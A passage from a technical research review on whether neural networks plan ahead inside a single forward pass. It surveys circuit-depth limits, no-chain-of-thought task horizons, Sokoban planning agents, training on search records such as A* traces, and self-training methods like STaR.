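A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, however it was trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a forward pass as a shallow circuit, one whose depth does not grow with the length of the input, and defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any such circuit can reach. A model cannot exceed this ceiling if its written reasoning is replaced by text that does not depend on that reasoning, such as filler.

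Their main test uses the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron looking the same. Given a list of these rotations, the model has to identify the single rotation that has the same effect as the whole list. The obvious method is to combine them one at a time, keeping a running result. For long enough lists, no shallow circuit should do meaningfully better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. He and colleagues take this from a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, which depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture that shallow circuits cannot solve every problem that slightly deeper ones can.

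Small transformers were trained to give the running result at every position without writing anything, to measure how far a forward pass could get. Two-layer networks could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. The limit can therefore be quite high, and it applies to Leela as much as to a language model. Following a single forcing line for seven plies need not come close to it, although comparing many branches would take much more computation.

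Models that learned to write the running result solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When He and colleagues replaced their written steps with filler, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the steps had the same effect after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On lists of 32 rotations, those models scored 71% to 80% with their written steps and under 2% without them.

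The limit on one pass cannot explain all of this. The models that had learned to write did no better than chance even on lists of 8 rotations, yet a network with the same four layers can follow about 30 when training requires it. The models were apparently large enough to do the calculation internally but had not learned to. This would be expected if writing had replaced internal calculation, although these models had also never practised answering without their written steps.

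He and colleagues ran similar tests on open models that write long chains of thought. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. Shuffling the chain's sentences made almost no difference, so by the end the model mainly needed to find the answer in the text. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

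### About three minutes of human work

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues) measures how much models can do without written reasoning. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding. For each model, it estimates how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right 50% of the time.

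For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. A second measure of difficulty was the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed for a correct answer. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could reason in writing, found a doubling time of 182 days. That is roughly a sixteenfold increase over two years, compared with fourfold without written reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. The tasks differed, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap fits the idea that recent training has improved what models do in text more than in a forward pass.

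The three-minute figure measures lookahead only indirectly. Some questions test factual recall, and others need long answers, which let a model spread its work over several forward passes. The figure is also a lower bound on what a model could work out without written reasoning, because models trained to reason in writing may do badly when they must answer at once.

Models have nevertheless become steadily better at answering without written reasoning. The trend began years before outcome-based reinforcement learning became common for language models, so larger models and more pretraining could explain it. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest contribution from rewards.

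### When the reward pushes reasoning inwards

Rewards should encourage internal lookahead more if the model has to answer at once or if writing is penalised. If the invented chess model writes out lines totalling 200 tokens, and each token reduces the reward by 0.001, the total penalty is 0.2. Writing also raises the success rate from 60% to 90%, so the model still does better by writing. At 0.002 per token, the penalty is 0.4, and the model does better by looking ahead internally and answering directly. Even at the lower rate, doing half of the steps internally would reduce the penalty by 0.1, much more than the 0.02 that internal lookahead added to the reward when writing wasn't penalised.

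He and colleagues prove that no training method can compress the reasoning for an inherently sequential task into a few tokens. They also trained small models to write down only some of the running results, so that each forward pass had to combine several rotations, but all of these models stayed at chance. When only a few steps were left out, the networks had enough layers to compute them, so training seems to have failed to find a solution that was available. Removing the written steps gradually may work better, as it did for the small transformer that learned to trace star graphs of depth six.

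Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban show that reward alone can produce internal planning in agents that cannot write. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one such network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It had learned to push boxes onto targets without training on labels from a search. Probes could read from its activations where it would later move and push each box. Adding the probes' directions to the last layer made it walk a longer route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along a longer route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and that obstacles cause the network to drop parts of a path. When two routes compete,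 the stronger one suppresses the other, which is better evidence of comparing alternatives than anyone has found in Leela. However, both networks run their layers three times for each move and carry their activations over to the next, so part of the planning extends beyond a single forward pass. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without this kind of memory.

Other agents trained by reward alone do not even learn to keep track of the present. In Allchin (2026), *When Does Reward Teach State?*, an agent sees a series of symbols and chooses about half of them itself. In one task, it earns a reward if the series contains an even number of 1s. A small recurrent network learned to keep this count perfectly when trained on the correct state at each step. When the same network was trained with a basic policy-gradient method, it did no better than random play,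 and probes found no sign of the count, even after five times as much training. A stronger method helped only partly.

The result depended on the task. Allchin's largest test included 103 tasks in which, as in tracking whether a count is odd or even, no symbol ever turns two different states into the same one. Probes failed to find the state adequately in 86 of them. When Allchin also rewarded each step by how much it improved the chance of success under optimal play, the agent represented the count about as well as one trained to predict it directly. This extra reward resembles the feedback from a search, because it gives the agent early information about how good its position is. These experiments test memory, not lookahead, but an agent can hardly plan from a state it does not represent.

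### Before and after reinforcement learning

No published study seems to measure lookahead inside a language model before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. The closest comparison is by Nainani and colleagues, who examined the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B on short programming tasks. Instruction training can combine several methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards.

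The researchers started with 60 tasks that the instruction-trained model solved, and could classify its method in 24 of them. By their definition, it planned in 13. For example, to sort a list by the second element of each pair, it represented the index "1" before writing the comma that leads to it. When they suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. In the other 11 tasks it improvised. The base model solved all 11 of those, but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning.

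The base model did plan in many of these cases, but often badly. When it had to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, it represented both the "2" from the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning but does not create it. This seems reasonable for the examples they traced, but the sample is small, and the tasks that involved planning may have been harder.

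More general studies of reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of features through training. Adding the changed features to the base model's activations recovered about 80% of the improvement in performance, which suggests that the base model already had most of the ability. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning added few new features and kept changing the importance of existing ones, whereas supervised training on a teacher's reasoning quickly added many. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists nine other studies of what further training changes inside models, but describes none of them as a test of lookahead.

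If reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of abilities the base model already has, much of the lookahead in a reasoning model probably comes from pretraining. But this evidence comes largely from models that could write out their reasoning, so the training put little pressure on them to look ahead inside the network. Researchers could test the effect of reward directly by training two copies of one base model on the same questions and rewards, letting only one copy write before answering. They could then look for representations of future steps in both copies and in the original. The questions would have to include easy cases and be solvable in one forward pass, or the copy that cannot write might fail for reasons unrelated to the reward.

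## What do language models learn from the results or records of a search?

A search program can solve many problems and save its work as text, and a language model can then train on that text by next-token prediction. How much this training rewards lookahead inside the network depends on how much of the search the text contains.

### Two targets for one puzzle

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, studied this with Countdown, the puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. In one of their problems, the model has to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The training text can give only the solution:

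- 74 + 24 = 98, then 36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18.

Or it can give a record of the search, which in a shortened and simplified form looks like this:

- Start with 74, 24, 36, 44. Try 74 − 44 = 30, leaving 24, 36, 30. Try 44 − 36 = 8, leaving 74, 24, 8. (Three more first steps follow.)
- Go to 24, 36, 30. Try 36 − 24 = 12, leaving 30, 12. Try 36 − 30 = 6, leaving 24, 6. (The search continues through the other positions.)
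- Go to 24, 6. Try 24 − 6 = 18. Target reached.

If the target is the solution alone, the model has to begin with 74 + 24. That step moves away from 18, and only the subtraction at the end justifies it, much as the checkmate justifies the knight sacrifice in chess. The model can't write out trial steps, so it has to work out the first step internally or guess. Like AlphaZero's label, this one contains a search's conclusion but not its steps. It is cruder, though, because it gives no credit for starting with 74 − 44, which leads to 18 just as well.

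If a model is trained to predict the record of a search, the first line is only the first thing the program tried, and a poor choice does little harm because the search can move on. Most later lines follow from numbers already in the text. The model therefore learns to search by writing out the search, computing a small step in each forward pass.

A network trained on search records generally still has to compute, in its forward pass, whatever the text leaves out. The search programs ranked their options with simple scores, such as the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers, but Gandhi and colleagues left these scores out of the text. A model that reproduces the programs' choices therefore has to estimate the scores internally.

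### Learning to write out a search

Gandhi and colleagues trained two models with 250 million parameters each from scratch on the same 500,000 problems, one on solutions and the other on search records. The records came from 12 versions of simple search programs, and only 57% of these records reached the target. Even so, the model trained on records solved 51.3% of problems with new sets of numbers, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on solutions.

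At about the same time, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (*Beyond A\**, 2024) trained models on records of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The record includes both numbers for every position. If A\* also breaks ties in a fixed way, a model can work out every token of the record from the earlier ones. In more than 90% of new mazes, models trained this way exactly reproduced the whole record, which was often thousands of tokens long. Later work on search records mostly builds on these two papers, although Yang and colleagues had already trained networks to imitate search procedures in 2022.

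The advantage over training on solutions was large in mazes, where models trained on records did better with a tenth of the data and a fifth to a tenth of the parameters. It was smaller in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle:

| Training text | Parameters | Sokoban puzzles solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 92.2% |
| A\* records and solutions | 45 million | 90.8% |
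| A\* records and solutions | 175 million | 93.2% |
| Records, then three rounds of retraining on shorter ones (Searchformer) | 45 million | 93.7% |

The gap between the largest solution-only model and Searchformer is about three puzzles on a test set of only 200. In Sokoban, enough parameters can apparently make up for training without the search record.

### What "internal" planning means in board games

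*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at DeepMind, 2024) uses "internal search" to mean that a language model writes out the search tree itself in a single response. Internal search is therefore written reasoning, spread over many forward passes. In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and uses the language model to suggest and evaluate moves.

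Schultz and colleagues started with a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the results of searches. Given a board, it lists legal moves, each followed by a token for the chance of winning, and then outputs the best move. In chess, the chances of winning used for training come from Stockfish. The model has to predict each of these tokens in a single forward pass, so training on them rewards lookahead in much the same way as training on the Stockfish scores that Ruoss and colleagues used. The moves appear in random order to encourage the model to evaluate each one separately. The model reached an estimated Elo rating of 2,923, almost the same as the rating of Ruoss's network in the same tournament. External search with 2,000 trials per move raised this to 3,209.

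To teach the model internal search, the researchers fine-tuned it on written search trees that followed up to five moves from each position, to a depth of up to three. In one example, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out the next step for its three best candidates, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model played better when it wrote larger trees.

The written search corrected the model's first guess, but training also directly penalised errors in that guess. Each tree starts with the win chances for the current position, and many fine-tuning examples had no tree at all, so the first guess had its own label from Stockfish. It would have no such label if training rewarded only the final move.

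### Searches retold as prose

Self-Play Search Distillation, which Molfetta and colleagues introduced in September 2026, turns searches into ordinary sentences. They trained AlphaZero-style players on four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, and ran 50 search trials for each recorded position. A program then described the chosen move, at most one alternative and at most one reply by the opponent, leaving out the search's numbers. The text is much closer to a short justification of the move than to a record of the 50 trials.

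The best results came from using this text indirectly. The model generated its own answer from the board alone. At each token, a frozen copy of the model that was also given the text computed probabilities for the next token. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. This rewards the model to some extent for looking ahead, because it has to match a copy that was shown which move the search preferred.

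In a control experiment, the copy read descriptions of moves by a simple rule-based player, which did no search. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Mean score on six mathematics benchmarks | Wins in held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% |
| Direct imitation of the search descriptions | 30.3 | 20% |
| Matching a copy that read the rule-based player's descriptions | 33.9 | 35% |
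| Matching a copy that read the search descriptions | 36.6 | 45% |

The control produced nearly four-fifths of the improvement in mathematics and two-thirds of the improvement in games, so most of the benefit came from something other than search. It may have come from practice in reasoning about rules and giving answers in the right format, since before training the model chose a legal move in only 65% of positions and illegal moves counted as failures. The remaining difference in mathematics is also fairly small, at 2.7 points. When Molfetta and colleagues scored the same training method under different evaluation settings, the result differed by 4.7 points (31.9 instead of 36.6).

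Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off improved from 48.3 to 51.4 in mathematics, but it also reached 51.0 with the rule-based player. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse at mathematics, and its game results were identical with both sources. The method may well teach useful habits of comparison, but these results are weak evidence that the habits come from search.

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, did something similar for chess puzzles. They used Stockfish to find the best line of play and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash explain it in four to ten sentences, as though it were discovering the solution itself. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 40,000 of these explanations, then rewarded it for correct first moves on another 40,000 puzzles.

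The model had solved almost no puzzles before this training. Fine-tuning raised its score to 40.9%, about the same as Gemini's 40.8%, and training with rewards then raised it to 48.1%. Hwang and colleagues' models had levelled off at 25–30% on a different set of puzzles. Tang and colleagues think rewards worked better for their model because the explanations had already taught it enough chess to succeed some of the time.

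The trained model's answers averaged 178 tokens, while Gemini used more than 6,000. An answer that short leaves little room to try moves that fail, so the model probably has to identify a promising move before it writes much. The explanations, like a finished proof, leave out failed attempts. They may reward lookahead inside the network more than a full record of the search would, though a good sense of typical tactics could also be enough to pick the right move.

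### What the network does without a useful record

These studies evaluated models by their moves, solutions and written text. They did not look for future steps by probing or patching activations, so their results are only indirect evidence of lookahead in the forward pass.

Some of the most useful indirect evidence comes from training models on search records that belong to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from solutions alone, and another from A\* records and solutions. For a third, they shuffled the records between mazes, so each correct solution followed a search of some other maze.

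On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on solutions alone found a correct path in 10.0% of cases, the model trained with matching records in 79.9%, and the model trained with shuffled records in 83.3%. None of the records that the last model wrote was a valid search of its maze, so searching in text cannot explain its success. It must have computed the path in its activations. It may have spread this computation over the many forward passes it took to write the irrelevant text. Learning to predict the records may also have made training easier in some other way.

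The model with matching records usually wrote valid searches when it found the right path. But shuffled records helped just as much, so its improvement doesn't prove that it relied on what it wrote. By contrast, He and colleagues found that their models failed on lists of rotations without their written steps.

In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what a model can do without writing a search record. They randomly shortened the A\* records during training. Some lacked the cost numbers, others also lacked about a third of the positions A\* had considered, and a few contained only the solution. The model then had to find paths through new 30×30 mazes without first writing out a search. In 80% of the mazes, at least one of its 64 attempts was an optimal path, compared with 30% for a model trained only on solutions.

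On a score that counts a failed attempt as 0 and an optimal path as 1, Dualformer's average attempt scored 0.91, compared with 0.50 for the other model, so the improvement did not come only from more varied guesses. Dualformer also did better than models trained on a mixture of complete records and bare solutions. Partly shortened records may therefore help a network perform internally the steps that it first learned to write. Xu and colleagues got a similar benefit in star graphs by removing written steps one at a time.

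Dualformer still writes its path one square at a time, so it doesn't have to work out the whole route before the first move. Researchers could test for lookahead at a fork where the wrong branch runs for some distance before it ends. Probes like those Bush and colleagues used on Sokoban agents could show whether the network represents squares beyond the fork. Changing those representations should change which branch it takes.

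### Is retraining on successful attempts like Expert Iteration?

A model can also produce its own training text. Gandhi and colleagues had their model attempt the training problems, then fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the target. Three rounds of this method, called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), raised the model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They describe STaR as a form of Expert Iteration, a term that an earlier abstract by Lehnert and colleagues uses for their own retraining.

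Language models can be trained in a way that resembles training on tree-search results. Instead of a tree search, the model writes a long attempt and the answer is checked. Training on the solutions this produces leads to better attempts in the next round.

AlphaZero's network learns to predict the result of a search without running the search, whereas a language model retrained on its own chains of thought learns to write them out again. The language model may become more accurate even if it does no more in each forward pass than before.

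Filtering, like other outcome rewards, can reinforce only attempts that the model already makes. After further training by STaR or a related reward method, Gandhi and colleagues' models solved about 36% of the training problems that the search programs had missed when generating the data, and about 4% of the problems that none of the programs could solve. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gets around this limit by adding steps from a known solution to the model's failed searches, which provides information that the model's own successes lack.

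A filter that checks only the answer also keeps faulty reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues took a model trained on matching records of mazes with loops and trained it further, rewarding correct paths. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid search fell from 81% to 43%. AlphaZero's search can also be wrong, but a program carries it out, so training on its results cannot corrupt the search procedure.

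Lehnert and colleagues' retraining comes closer to Expert Iteration because it favours short searches. They sampled 32 attempts at each Sokoban puzzle and kept the shortest one that led to an optimal solution, provided it was shorter than the original record. After three rounds, Searchformer's records were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. Some of the selected attempts were probably short because the model happened to explore the right position first. To do this regularly, it has to predict which positions lead to the goal, so selecting for short records somewhat rewards looking ahead in the forward pass. However, a better rule of thumb for ranking positions would also shorten the search.

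A still closer match would be to let a model reason at length, discard the reasoning, and train the model to give the same answer immediately. As in AlphaZero's training, the model then has to match the result of a slower procedure without running it. Su and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yu and colleagues that trains a model this way.
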